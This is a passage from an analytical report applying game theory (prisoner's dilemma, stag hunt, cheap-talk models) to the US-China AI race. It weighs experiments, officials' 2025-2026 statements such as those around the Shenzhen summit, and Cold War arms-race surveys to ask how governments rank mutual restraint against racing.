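Katzke and Futerman's argument also depends heavily on the assumption about survival, which leaves out Kydd's expansionist, the kind of state that would exploit a rival's restraint. The assumption is reasonable in a reply to people who say that the United States must race in self-defence, but it means that the argument can't be used to establish whether either government really is a security seeker.

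Root finds that pre-emptive strikes intensify competition, while Katzke and Futerman treat them as a reason not to compete. Both effects are plausible, because the threat of attack gives each side another reason to fear its rival but also makes a lead less valuable.

### How likely does catastrophe have to be?

The point at which a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt is easiest to see in a model with very few parts. If nobody builds superintelligence, each side gets 0. If one side builds it, there is a probability d of a catastrophe that costs everyone |D|. Otherwise the builder gains W and the other side loses W. If both build, each has a 50% chance of being first, and only the first system matters. The payoffs are:

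- R = 0
- T = (1 − d)W − d|D|
- P = −d|D|
- S = −(1 − d)W − d|D|

As long as catastrophe is possible but not certain, T is greater than P, P is greater than S, and R is greater than P. That leaves only the comparison between R and T. Mutual restraint comes first when d|D| is greater than (1 − d)W, which means when

d > W / (W + |D|).

The race turns from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt once catastrophe is likely enough. The threshold is a 50% probability if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. So anyone who says that the race remains a prisoner's dilemma until catastrophe is more likely than not is assuming that the end of human control is no worse than winning is good.

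The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose, so fear of a rival's victory cannot turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, though it does raise the trust threshold. With a 20% chance of catastrophe, W = 1 and |D| = 9, the threshold is 44% if the payoff from losing is −1 and 71% if it is −5.

If losing is less bad, the game can be a deadlock, in which both sides prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint. When losing is half as bad as winning is good, and catastrophe is again nine times as bad as winning is good, this happens if the chance of catastrophe is below about 2.7%. From there to 10% the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above 10% it is a stag hunt. Analysts who agree on the payoffs but disagree about the probability of catastrophe could therefore place the same two countries in different games.

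The formula uses the same d whether one side builds or both do, which is a weakness if a lone developer would be more careful. In that case, the comparison between R and T should use the lone developer's risk. Suppose the risk is 12% in a mutual race but 5% when only one side builds, and |D| is nine times W. Using 12% for both cases gives a stag hunt. But with the lone developer's 5%, T is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5, which is better than the 0 from mutual restraint, so the government is in a prisoner's dilemma. Evidence that competition makes AI dangerous can therefore support the prisoner's dilemma, if the danger comes from rushing and would largely disappear once the rival stopped.

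The value of winning is just as uncertain. A leader who hoped that superintelligence would extend his own life by many years might put W close to |D| and would then want to build it alone even at a 40% risk.

### Four worlds

In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow one country to be ahead of the other and let each country's own choice affect the danger. Each country either pauses, which makes its system perfectly safe (s = 1), or races, which creates a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins (s = 0.85). They chose 15% after looking at surveys in which many AI researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance.

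A safe win has a payoff of 1 and a catastrophe has a payoff of −C. Here W is the winner's advantage, so a country that loses the race without a catastrophe gets 1 − W, which is nothing when W = 1 and as much as the winner gets when W = 0. Uncertainty about the technology is σ, and when it is small, a little extra speed makes victory much more likely.

Let r be the rival's chance of winning when both countries make the same choice, and let k = (1 − s)/σ. Two thresholds then determine what a country does.

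- If the rival pauses, pausing is best when C ≥ (W/(1 − s))(1 − e^(−k))r − 1.
- If the rival races, pausing is best when C ≥ (sW/(1 − s))(e^k − 1)r − 1.

For equal rivals r is one half. With W = 1, s = 0.85 and σ = 0.2, k is 0.75. The first threshold is (1/0.15) × 0.528 × 0.5 − 1, or 0.76. The second is (0.85/0.15) × 1.117 × 0.5 − 1, or 2.16. The payoffs show what happens on either side of them:

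| Cost of catastrophe (C) | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.27 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.17 | Stag hunt |
| 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.07 | Harmony |

Below 0.76, racing is the dominant strategy, and the countries are in a world Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 0.76 and 2.16 they are in Trust, and above 2.16 they are in Safe Harmony, where both pause. Harmony is possible here because a country that joins a race adds to the danger. The chance of catastrophe is 15% when both race but about 10% if one pauses, since the paused country may still win and its system would be safe.

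These thresholds are much lower than the simpler formula's, which at the same 15% risk puts the crossover where catastrophe is 5.7 times as bad as winning is good, rather than 0.76 times. The main reason is that the two models treat a pause differently. Roussel and colleagues describe it as a moratorium, but in their equations two paused countries still compete until one wins safely, so each keeps a 50% chance of the whole prize. In the simpler model, restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence and nobody gets the prize. A government with the same fear of catastrophe in both models could therefore rank slow, safe development first in Roussel and colleagues' model but reject a real ban in the simpler one.

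The thresholds also depend on the other assumptions. If the countries are surer about the technology (σ = 0.1), racing is dominant up to a cost of 1.59 and both countries pause only above 8.86. If the winner's advantage then falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds drop to 0.81 and 5.91. Confidence that ASI can be built and a belief that the winner takes everything both favour racing.

The fourth world, Subversion, appears when one country is well ahead. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning when both make the same choice, and the other numbers are as in the table. The leader then does best to pause, whatever the laggard does, once C is above 0.27. The laggard does best to race, whatever the leader does, until C reaches 1.81. So if C is 1, the leader has the harmony ranking and the laggard has the prisoner's dilemma ranking, even though they agree about the danger. The leader can accept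 the risk of pausing because its chance of winning drops only from 80% to 65% if the laggard races. A real pause would probably reduce that chance by more, particularly if it meant stopping work rather than just taking more care.

### What people did when only the risk changed

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran a small version of the race with 471 people recruited online, 340 of whom completed it. Pairs of participants played rival companies and repeatedly chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

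The company that had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the winner's share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The researchers had predicted that participants would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction held. After the first round, participants in both the 60% and 90% groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, they chose it 64% of the time.

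The rival's behaviour mattered more. If a participant's rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that the participant would do so next were about 2.4 times as high. This result comes from an exploratory analysis and does not prove that one choice caused the other. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, participants chose Unsafe less often the further ahead they were, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. When the participant had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimate was that participants chose Unsafe more often the further ahead they were.

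The payoffs are useful because the researchers set them, so they don't have to be inferred. A single round is a deadlock game in which a player earns 2.4 for choosing Unsafe against Safe, 2 if both choose Unsafe, 1 if both choose Safe, and 0.6 for choosing Safe against Unsafe. Over the whole race, which lasts nine rounds on average, two players who always choose Safe expect 59 each, and two who always choose Unsafe expect 68 each before accounting for the risk of a setback. Once the maximum risk passes about 13%, the expected value of always choosing Unsafe falls below 59. Both players then do better if both always choose Safe, and the race as a whole is a social dilemma.

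If players could only choose always Safe or always Unsafe, the three groups would have faced these games:

| Maximum risk | R | T | P | S | Game | Unsafe choices after round one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 56% |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the maximum risk is between about 13% and 51%, and none of the groups was in that range. To hold back, a player in the 60% group would have needed to be 68% sure that the rival would also hold back, while a player in the 90% group would have needed to be only 3% sure. Yet the two groups behaved almost identically, so an observer who saw only their choices could not have worked out how different their payoffs were.

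Real players had more options than the table allows. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once and then plays safely wins by half a step. Even in the 90% group, that earns about 97 on average, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe. When Fernández Domingos and Han added strategies that copy the rival's last move, always choosing Safe was no longer an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. Like these players, a government can cheat a little, so a model that allows only a full race or a full pause may make restraint look more stable than it is.

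The experiment also differs from the AI models in that the setback hurts only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt both countries. The participants had only a few pounds at stake, so their choices are poor evidence of how a government would behave if it feared for its survival.

### Whose beliefs?

The models describe what a government should prefer if it holds certain beliefs about the technology, but they do not measure what any government believes or prefers. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the benefits and risks in the same way, and acknowledge that real countries may not. Suppose two governments both think catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, but one puts the probability of catastrophe at 5% and the other at 20%. In the simple model, the first government has the prisoner's dilemma ranking and the second has the stag hunt ranking.

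Roussel and colleagues accept that governments act on the cost they perceive, and argue that this perceived cost is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems, a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity, and the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up. This is reasonable evidence that more people are worried, but it doesn't show that Washington or Beijing has passed a threshold, because a government could sensibly fund a safety institute whether it put C at 0.5 or at 2.5.

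It is also unclear whose payoffs a model should use. Roussel and colleagues note that a US governing party is playing an election game as well as an international one, and that short-term decisions may go against the country's long-term interest. A president who expects the benefits of a lead before the next election and the worst dangers long after it could prefer a unilateral lead, even if mutual restraint would be best for the country as a whole.

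## How much do official statements tell us?

Officials can say almost anything about how their government ranks the outcomes of a race, so their statements may not help an outsider who cannot infer the ranking from the race itself. Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and is not bound by it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) adds that the listener cannot verify the message. Most official statements about the AI race fit this description.

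Farrell and Rabin think that the value of cheap talk depends on whether the speaker would gain from a lie. They reject two common views. Some economists dismiss cheap talk because liars can use it too, and others assume that people who can talk will reach the best agreement open to them.

### When a speaker has no reason to lie

In their first example, a company wants to hire Sally for one of two jobs, a demanding one that suits an able person and an undemanding one that suits a less able person. Only Sally knows how able she is. If she is able, the demanding job is worth 2 to her and the undemanding one 0. If she is less able, the demanding job is worth 0 to her and the undemanding one 1. Either way, she prefers the job that suits her, so the company can believe what she tells it. Now suppose better pay makes the demanding job worth 2 to a less able Sally as well. She will then claim to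 be able whether or not she is, so the company learns nothing from her claim.

Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. A promise must also be self-committing, meaning that the speaker, once believed, does best to keep it.

Incentives can also be mixed. If Sally wants to overstate her ability only slightly, the company can't trust an exact figure from her, but it may be able to trust a vague claim. Similarly, a government that wants to seem slightly more cautious about AI than it is might be honest about whether it fears a catastrophe, but not about how much it fears one.

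### Why a promise to hold back proves so little

The game theorist Robert Aumann, in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), gave an example in which a promise to cooperate fails the first test. Farrell and Rabin retell it with two hunters, Artemis and Calliope. Each gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. In this report's notation, R is 9, T is 8, P is 7 and S is 0, which makes the game a stag hunt with a trust threshold of 7/8.

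Suppose Artemis has decided to hunt rabbits. She gets 7 if Calliope does the same and 8 if Calliope hunts the stag, so she gains if she can persuade Calliope to hunt the stag by promising to hunt it too. She would make the same promise if she meant to keep it, because she would need Calliope's help. Calliope therefore can't infer from the promise what Artemis will do, only that Artemis wants her to hunt the stag, which she already knew.

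The objection applies to AI whenever T is greater than P, whatever the value of R. A government that intends to race gets T if its rival holds back and P if its rival races, so it would like the rival to believe the statement "we will hold back if you do". In the tables used earlier, a racing government gains 2 from its rival's restraint in the prisoner's dilemma and 1 in both the stag hunt and deadlock, so the objection applies in all three games.

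There are exceptions, though both are probably rare among governments. In Skyrms's version of the stag hunt, T equals P, so a hare hunter has no reason to mislead anyone. In an AI race, T could even fall below P if a lone racer were likely to provoke an attack.

Aumann's argument is most convincing if Artemis has made up her mind before she speaks. If she hasn't, she can reason that Calliope will believe her and hunt stag, in which case she earns 9 by keeping her promise and 8 by breaking it. The promise is therefore self-committing, although it isn't self-signalling. Farrell and Rabin find Aumann's argument forceful but suspect that talk would still help the two hunters coordinate a lot. They expect talk to fail in a prisoner's dilemma, because a player who is believed still does better by cheating.

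This reply gives two governments with stag hunt preferences some reason to trust each other's promises if each already knows the other's preferences. An outsider doesn't know those preferences and can't infer them from the promise, because a government with prisoner's dilemma preferences can make the same one.

### What happened when people made promises

In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) tested Aumann's claim on 252 people in Barcelona, nearly all of them students. They played ten rounds with changing partners. In each pair, one person marked on a slip of paper which move they intended to play, and the other read it before choosing. Charness used three stag hunts, all with R = 90, T = 80 and P = 70, and with S at 50, 10 or 0. He also ran stag hunts with no messages, a version in which the sender chose a move before writing the message, and a prisoner's dilemma with T = 120, R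 = 90, P = 70 and S = 10.

| Game | Senders who promised to cooperate | Promises that the sender kept | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, message before choice | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, choice before message | 82% | 57% | 38% |
| Stag hunt, no message | – | – | 16% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before choice | 79% | 10% | 2% |

When senders sent their message before choosing a move, talk worked almost as well as Farrell and Rabin could have hoped, and about equally well in all three stag hunts, although the trust threshold ranged from 67% to 88%. When senders chose their move first, the results varied widely between groups of players. In one group, senders and receivers all cooperated after every promise, while in another almost nobody did. Charness's most cautious statistical test showed no significant difference between this version and the game without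 messages.

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found much less trust. Their main experiment had 160 participants in Manchester, who played ten rounds against a different opponent each time. In the sessions with messages, both players announced their intentions at the same moment by computer. The researchers compared a game in which T equals P with one in which T is greater:

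| R | T | P | S | Agreements to cooperate that both players kept | Pairs in which both cooperated, without and with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 800 | 800 | 0 | 93% (137 of 148) | 2% and 70% |
| 1000 | 900 | 700 | 0 | 25% (32 of 130) | 5.5% and 18.5% |

Players promised to cooperate about equally often in the two games, at 86% and 81%, but kept their word far less often in the second, as Aumann would have predicted. Charness later ran the second game in Barcelona with written messages from only one player, and both players cooperated in 84% of pairs. He was not certain why the results differed. Messages from both sides may be harder to interpret, a written promise may feel more binding than a computer message, or the students in Barcelona may have expected more of each other.

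Negotiations between two governments over AI are closer to the versions of the game in which players trusted each other less. Both sides talk, and both have usually chosen a course and paid for much of it before their leaders meet. But the players were strangers who met once and played for small sums, whereas governments have reputations to protect.

Both experiments concern whether promises help the players, but Charness's prisoner's dilemma also shows how much an outsider who didn't know which game the sender was in could learn from a promise. Senders promised to cooperate in 95% of stag hunt rounds and 79% of prisoner's dilemma rounds, so a promise has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 in favour of the stag hunt and would raise its probability from 50% to 55%. The outsider would learn more from an announcement that the sender would not cooperate. Only 4.5% of stag hunt senders made one,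 compared with 21% of prisoner's dilemma senders. That is a ratio of 4.6 in favour of the prisoner's dilemma, which would raise its probability from 50% to 82%.

### How talk can stop a race that fear has made certain

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) reaches a stranger conclusion about tough talk. It uses the model mentioned earlier, in which a small chance of meeting a determined racer makes the others more and more afraid until everyone arms.

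Each government decides whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, both get 0. Building costs a government c, which only that government knows. A government that builds alone gains μ from its advantage, and one that holds back while its rival builds loses d. The payoffs are therefore R = 0, T = μ − c, P = −c and S = −d. A government has the stag hunt ranking if its cost is above μ and the prisoner's dilemma ranking if its cost is below μ.

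Suppose that every cost between 0 and 10 is equally likely, μ is 0.1 and d is 12. Then 99% of governments have the stag hunt ranking and 1% are certain to build. That 1% chance of facing a builder leads a government with a cost of 0.2 to build too, because it would lose little by building and a lot by being unarmed if its rival builds. Once every government with a cost up to 0.22 builds, the chance of facing a builder is 2.2%, which leads governments with costs up to 0.36 to build. The share that builds rises from 1% to 2.2%, 3.6% and 5.3%, and by the eighteenth step it includes everyone. Even the government with the highest cost builds, although it would hold back if it saw a 17% chance that its rival would hold back too. Every pair races, even though in 98% of pairs both governments most want mutual restraint.

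The fear spreads to everyone if F(c)d is at least c for every possible cost, where F(c) is the share of governments whose cost is c or less. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition. It fails if governments with low costs are too rare to frighten those with slightly higher costs. The spread of fear also depends on both rankings being secret. If both sides knew that one government's cost was 5, that government could safely hold back, and so could every rival with the stag hunt ranking.

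Now suppose that both governments can first send either a conciliatory message or an aggressive one. Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium with three groups. With the numbers above, it looks like this:

| Government | Share | Message | What it does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough (cost below 1.5) | 15% | Conciliatory | Always builds |
| Fairly tough (cost from 1.5 to 2.0) | 5% | Aggressive | Builds unless the rival was aggressive too |
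| Normal (cost above 2.0) | 80% | Conciliatory | Builds only if the rival was aggressive |

Normal governments sound peaceful because they mean it, while very tough ones do so because they want to arm against a rival that doesn't. After two conciliatory messages, a normal government still sees a 16% chance that its rival will build, and it accepts that risk. A fairly tough government won't, so it sounds aggressive to find out exactly what its rival will do, even though this usually means a race. Because fairly tough governments identify themselves this way, fear no longer spreads through them from the very tough to the normal. Both sides now hold back in about 63% of pairs, up from none. If only 0.1% of governments had the prisoner's dilemma ranking, the figure would be about 85%.

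Baliga and Sjöström give historical examples of each kind of talk. In 1935, Hitler signed a naval agreement that limited the German fleet to 35% of the British one, without intending to keep it. Britain's proposal of a "naval holiday" before the First World War was a sincere attempt to stop a race. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it.

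In this equilibrium, every government with the prisoner's dilemma ranking sends the conciliatory message, so an aggressive message proves that the sender has the stag hunt ranking. The opposite happened in Charness's experiment, where students announced defection mostly when playing the prisoner's dilemma. We can't be very confident that either result applies to real governments, because the model has other equilibria, including one in which everybody ignores the messages, and the students had no voters to please. But since the model and the experiment disagree, tough talk alone is poor evidence that a government prefers to race.

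### Who else is listening?

In these models and experiments, players speak only to each other, but officials also speak to voters, legislators, companies and allies. A defence official who wants a larger budget gains if legislators believe China is close behind, whichever outcome his government ranks first. A diplomat who wants credit abroad gains by overstating his government's willingness to cooperate. Farrell and Rabin suggest that a sensible listener asks why the speaker would want people to believe a statement, and an official's reason may have nothing to do with the rival.

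However, hostile statements can harm the state that makes them, because a state that concludes another is hostile may build arms, change alliances or strike first. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, found that when a model of crisis bargaining includes these responses, an adversary's cheap talk can change what states believe about its intentions. An official who exaggerates the rivalry to win votes may therefore provoke the rival into racing harder.

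A statement deserves more weight when the speaker stands to lose by making it. Suppose a president tells voters who want to beat China that he would give up an American lead if China stopped too, which gains him nothing at home. If 10% of governments with stag hunt preferences would take that risk and only 2% of those with prisoner's dilemma preferences would, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises the probability of a stag hunt from 50% to 83%. These percentages are invented, but the same words in a speech to foreign diplomats would surely have a ratio much closer to one.

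Admitting that it would keep racing even if its rival stopped can also go against a government's interest, because the admission gives the rival a reason not to stop and may lose the government the chance of a unilateral lead. But if voters reward toughness, the announcement also has a benefit, and a government with the stag hunt ranking might make it too. Confidential surveys and archives are useful partly because they record what people said without some of these audiences listening.

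### What an official would have to say

To tell the games apart, a statement has to compare mutual restraint with something else. These are plain ways of making each comparison:

| Comparison | Plain wording | Games it fits |
|---|---|---|
| P over S | "We cannot stop while they race." | All three |
| T over P | "We would rather lead than be level." | All three |
| R over P | "We would both be better off if we both stopped." | Stag hunt, prisoner's dilemma |
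| R over T | "If they stopped, we would stop, even if we could get ahead." | Stag hunt |
| T over R | "Even if they stopped, we would go on." | Prisoner's dilemma, deadlock |

In the major US and Chinese statements of 2025 and 2026, officials mostly don't compare R with T. President Trump's remarks about China fit the view that falling behind is the worst outcome, but the statements about cooperation don't. They mostly concern how to make a race safer.

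### Fear of second place

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House said the United States and its allies had to win a race for global dominance in AI. It ranked winning above losing, arguing that the country with the largest AI industry would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. In a statement at the front of the plan, Trump also called for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance, ranking a lead above parity, or T over P. He began that sentence by describing competitors who were already racing, so his statement doesn't cover the case in which they stop.

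Trump made a similar argument in September 2026. According to ABC7's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he worried about ceding America's edge over China and thought winning would help address the technology's risks. The worry is about S. The claim about risk also bears on T, because if a lone leader can develop AI more safely, T becomes more attractive compared with both P and R. But he did not say that an American lead would be safer than a halt on both sides.

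Trump returned to the subject in an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, which CBS broadcast on 8 November. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* gives the question as whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China. Trump replied that he didn't mind guardrails but didn't want regulations that would put the country in "a deep second position". Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* quotes him as adding, "If we don't have it, China's going to have it."

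This expresses little besides a preference for P over S. Trump was describing American restraint while China carries on, and he called the result "an unbelievable disadvantage". His remark that China has no guardrails is about whether he trusts China to hold back, not how he ranks the outcomes, and a government with prisoner's dilemma preferences would find it a convenient excuse for racing.

His wish to stay first doesn't rule out a preference for mutual restraint either. He said the United States was already "leading number one", and a halt on both sides might preserve that lead. The same halt could leave China permanently second, so Beijing may value it less than Washington does.

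We can learn more from Trump's remarks about the danger. Lautier, in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, reports that Douthat mentioned industry leaders who put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10%. Trump answered that China would have the technology anyway, that the risk was not as real as people said, and that it could be managed. He also said that whoever wins the race wins. In the earlier simple model of catastrophe, a government that puts a high value on winning and a low probability on catastrophe has the prisoner's dilemma or deadlock ranking. If Trump believes what he told CBS, he probably prefers a unilateral lead to mutual restraint.

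He has reasons to play down the danger whatever he believes, since admitting it would strengthen the case for regulations he has resisted. But he has played it down repeatedly. Financial Express reports that in September he told a technology conference by telephone that fears of an AI takeover were a "hoax". He risks little by repeating a claim to a friendly audience, so this is modest evidence, though it bears on R and T more directly than anything he said about China.

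### Safer racing

Treasury Secretary Bessent sounded much more cooperative on 10 November, when he presented the plan for shared testing methods and incident alerts to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026), he spoke of reconciling "the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership".

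Since the plan would not slow development, Bessent was comparing a mutual race that has some precautions with one that has none, and all three kinds of government could prefer the first. Even in deadlock, where both governments want to race, they would rather avoid a war caused by a misunderstanding. Bessent also warned that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. This warning probably deserves slightly more weight, because with a summit a week away and an audience interested in good relations, he had more reason to be warm.

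Xi Jinping's words are just as hard to place in a ranking. According to Rediff (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump at their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". A government can want human control over AI whether both countries show restraint, both race or it leads alone. Xi was also speaking as a host, and a host loses nothing by calling for joint safety. His statement is slight evidence that China sees some danger, but it doesn't show what China would give up to reduce it.

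### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

The most specific promise from the same meeting concerned military decisions, and it is known mainly from Bessent. As he described it to the US broadcaster CNBC, humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, and AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The first limit covers every military decision, while the second covers only major actions. Xinhua's sentence about human control doesn't mention the military. Because there is no written text, either government could later adopt the narrower version without openly breaking its word.

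The understanding at least concerns restraint by both sides. Taken at face value, it means that both leaders prefer a world in which humans make military decisions to one in which neither side insists on it, so they rank R over P, but in a much smaller game about military command. Whether they also rank R over T in that game depends on whether either would hand more decisions to machines if the other did not. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US research organisation, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to speed up decisions and act faster than their adversaries. That advantage would be greatest against an opponent that still waited for human approval.

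A leader may also want humans in command because a machine that can start a war without him takes away some of his power. In that case he has the harmony ranking, and would keep the promise whatever his rival did.

Trump's other remarks in Shenzhen bear more directly on restraint in development. VOA reports that he told the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders there that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. He called it "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements" that people had to watch. If he meant to reject every limit, including one that bound China equally, he was ranking a race above mutual restraint, as a deadlock government would.

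Trump may have meant only that he rejects international regulators, which would leave room for a bargain with Xi. His supporters at home would also have liked the line whatever his ranking was. But a government that wanted its rival to slow down would have had good reason to sound more accommodating in China, and Trump didn't. The remark is some evidence that Washington doesn't have a stag hunt ranking, and better evidence than another warning about second place would have been.

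## Can governments' rankings be measured directly?

In public, officials rarely compare mutual restraint with a unilateral lead, but a researcher can ask them to in a questionnaire. Historians can read what officials told one another in private once the archives open. Scholars tried both methods on the nuclear arms race and came to different conclusions about which game from game theory described it.

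### Asking senators about the nuclear race

Researchers in the 1980s usually modelled the nuclear arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1985) tested that model against evidence of what each side wanted. He used survey data from the US Senate, surveyed stand-ins for the Soviet political elite, and reviewed what both governments had declared. He concluded that the two sides saw the payoffs differently and that neither saw them accurately, which he called a perceptual dilemma.

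Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, defined the term by three conditions: both sides prefer mutual arms reductions to every other outcome, both consider disarming while the other arms the worst outcome, and each believes the other would most like to arm alone.

Each side ranks mutual restraint (R) first and holding back while the other races (S) last. If each also prefers a unilateral lead to a mutual race, as seems likely, both have the stag hunt ranking. They race because each expects the other to exploit its restraint.

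Each government therefore thinks it is in a mixed pair. In a real mixed pair its suspicion would be justified, but in a perceptual dilemma better information could end the race. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to find out what each side wants and what it thinks the other wants.

### What happened when one player disarmed first

*Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1987) describes a follow-up experiment in which some participants played a prisoner's dilemma and others played a perceptual dilemma. The experiment compared two strategies for playing against them. Status Quo matched what the participant did. Disarmament Initiatives cooperated unconditionally at first, then started matching.

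Under Status Quo, participants in both games kept competing, and their attitudes and emotions stayed competitive, so an observer would have found it hard to tell the games apart. Under Disarmament Initiatives, however, participants in the perceptual dilemma cooperated significantly more than those in the prisoner's dilemma.

The experiment can't show which game the superpowers were playing, because Plous chose the games himself. But it suggests that two governments that always match each other could hide their rankings indefinitely.

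In his 1993 article, Plous proposed that a government could end a perceptual dilemma with a clear, time-limited series of disarmament initiatives. The time limit matters because the government loses something in each round that it holds back alone. In the stag hunt table, it gets 0 instead of 2 in such a round, so it loses 6 over three rounds. If the rival then joins in, the government gets 4 instead of 2 in every later round. With an even chance that the rival joins in, the expected gain makes up for the loss only if at least six more rounds follow. If S, the payoff for holding back alone, is −10 instead of 0, the government loses 36 over three rounds and needs at least 36 more to make up for it. A government that fears losing the AI race for good would be unlikely to wait that long.

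### Could flattering answers look like a perceptual dilemma?

The most serious problem with Plous's surveys is that people may flatter their own country. Suppose both governments have the prisoner's dilemma ranking, so each most wants to arm alone. An American respondent who says that Washington most wants mutual disarmament, but Moscow most wants to arm alone, is wrong about Washington and right about Moscow. If Soviet respondents make the same mistake in reverse, the answers look exactly like those from a true perceptual dilemma. Surveying more people would not help, since they might all have the same reason to flatter their own country.

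The more common such flattery is, the less an observer can learn from the answers. Suppose 90% of officials from stag hunt governments would put mutual restraint first, and so would 60% of officials from prisoner's dilemma governments, because it sounds better. The answer then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises the probability of a stag hunt from 50% to 60%. If a more careful survey could cut the share of prisoner's dilemma officials who answer this way to 20%, the same answer would raise the probability from 50% to 82%. As this invented example shows, how a researcher asks the question can matter more than how many people answer it.

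People from other countries have less reason to flatter either side. In an Australian study that followed Plous's first article, federal parliamentarians, members of the Chamber of Commerce, and army and peace groups saw a prisoner's dilemma between the superpowers more often than a perceptual dilemma, and often thought both countries were aggressive. Plous later asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate the preferences of Soviet and American leaders, and used their answers as part of his evidence for the perceptual dilemma.

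Neither group settles the matter. Australian legislators had to guess American and Soviet preferences from the same public behaviour as everyone else, and that behaviour fits both games. But the Australian results count against the assumption that a neutral observer would naturally see two peaceful governments that had misread each other.

The Soviet stand-ins are a further weakness, because their answers show what they thought Soviet leaders wanted, or what they themselves would have wanted in the leaders' place. Later researchers could work with Soviet specialists directly, as in *Mutual Security* (edited by Smoke and Kortunov, 1991), a joint study by Brown University's Center for Foreign Policy Development and the Soviet Academy of Sciences' Institute for the USA and Canada. Specialists at a Soviet state institute were probably closer to Moscow's policy debates than any stand-in, but they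 did not make the decisions and had reason to be careful about what they published.

In 1993, Plous wrote that Soviet and US preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma through much of the Cold War, but that the perceptual dilemma was a better model of the more recent arms race. A survey is therefore evidence about the period when people answered it. If two governments' rankings could change within one arms race, a good 2023 survey of AI officials might already be out of date.

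### A senator's ranking and a government's

Even if senators answer honestly, they are only part of a government. The US Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so 34 out of 100 can block one. If 60 senators ranked mutual restraint first, the average of all the senators' answers would suggest a stag hunt, but the Senate would still reject the agreement if the other 40 voted against it.

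A government made up of several factions may not have a consistent ranking at all. Suppose three equally powerful groups of officials all put falling behind last but disagree about the rest:

| Group | Ranking of the other three outcomes |
|---|---|
| Fears the technology most | R > T > P |
| Wants national advantage most | T > P > R |
| Wants the benefits soon but fears any monopoly | P > R > T |

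If any two groups can outvote the remaining one, the government prefers R to T, T to P, and P to R. Voting theorists call this kind of cycle Condorcet's paradox. Whether the government behaves like a stag hunt or a deadlock government then depends on which two outcomes its officials are comparing. An outsider who asked only one of the groups would get a clear but misleading answer.

### What American officials wrote in 1955

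Private papers avoid some of these problems because officials wrote them to persuade colleagues, not to impress a researcher. The disarmament talks of the mid-1950s show how much such papers can add.

*The Decade Under Khrushchev 1954-1964* (Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths, 1965) describes the Soviet position on disarmament between September 1954 and May 1955 as oscillating. In September 1954 Moscow dropped its old demand for an unconditional ban on nuclear weapons and agreed to negotiate from a British and French plan for disarming in stages. On 10 May 1955 it made a proposal that accepted much of the Western position. The United States then withdrew from that position.

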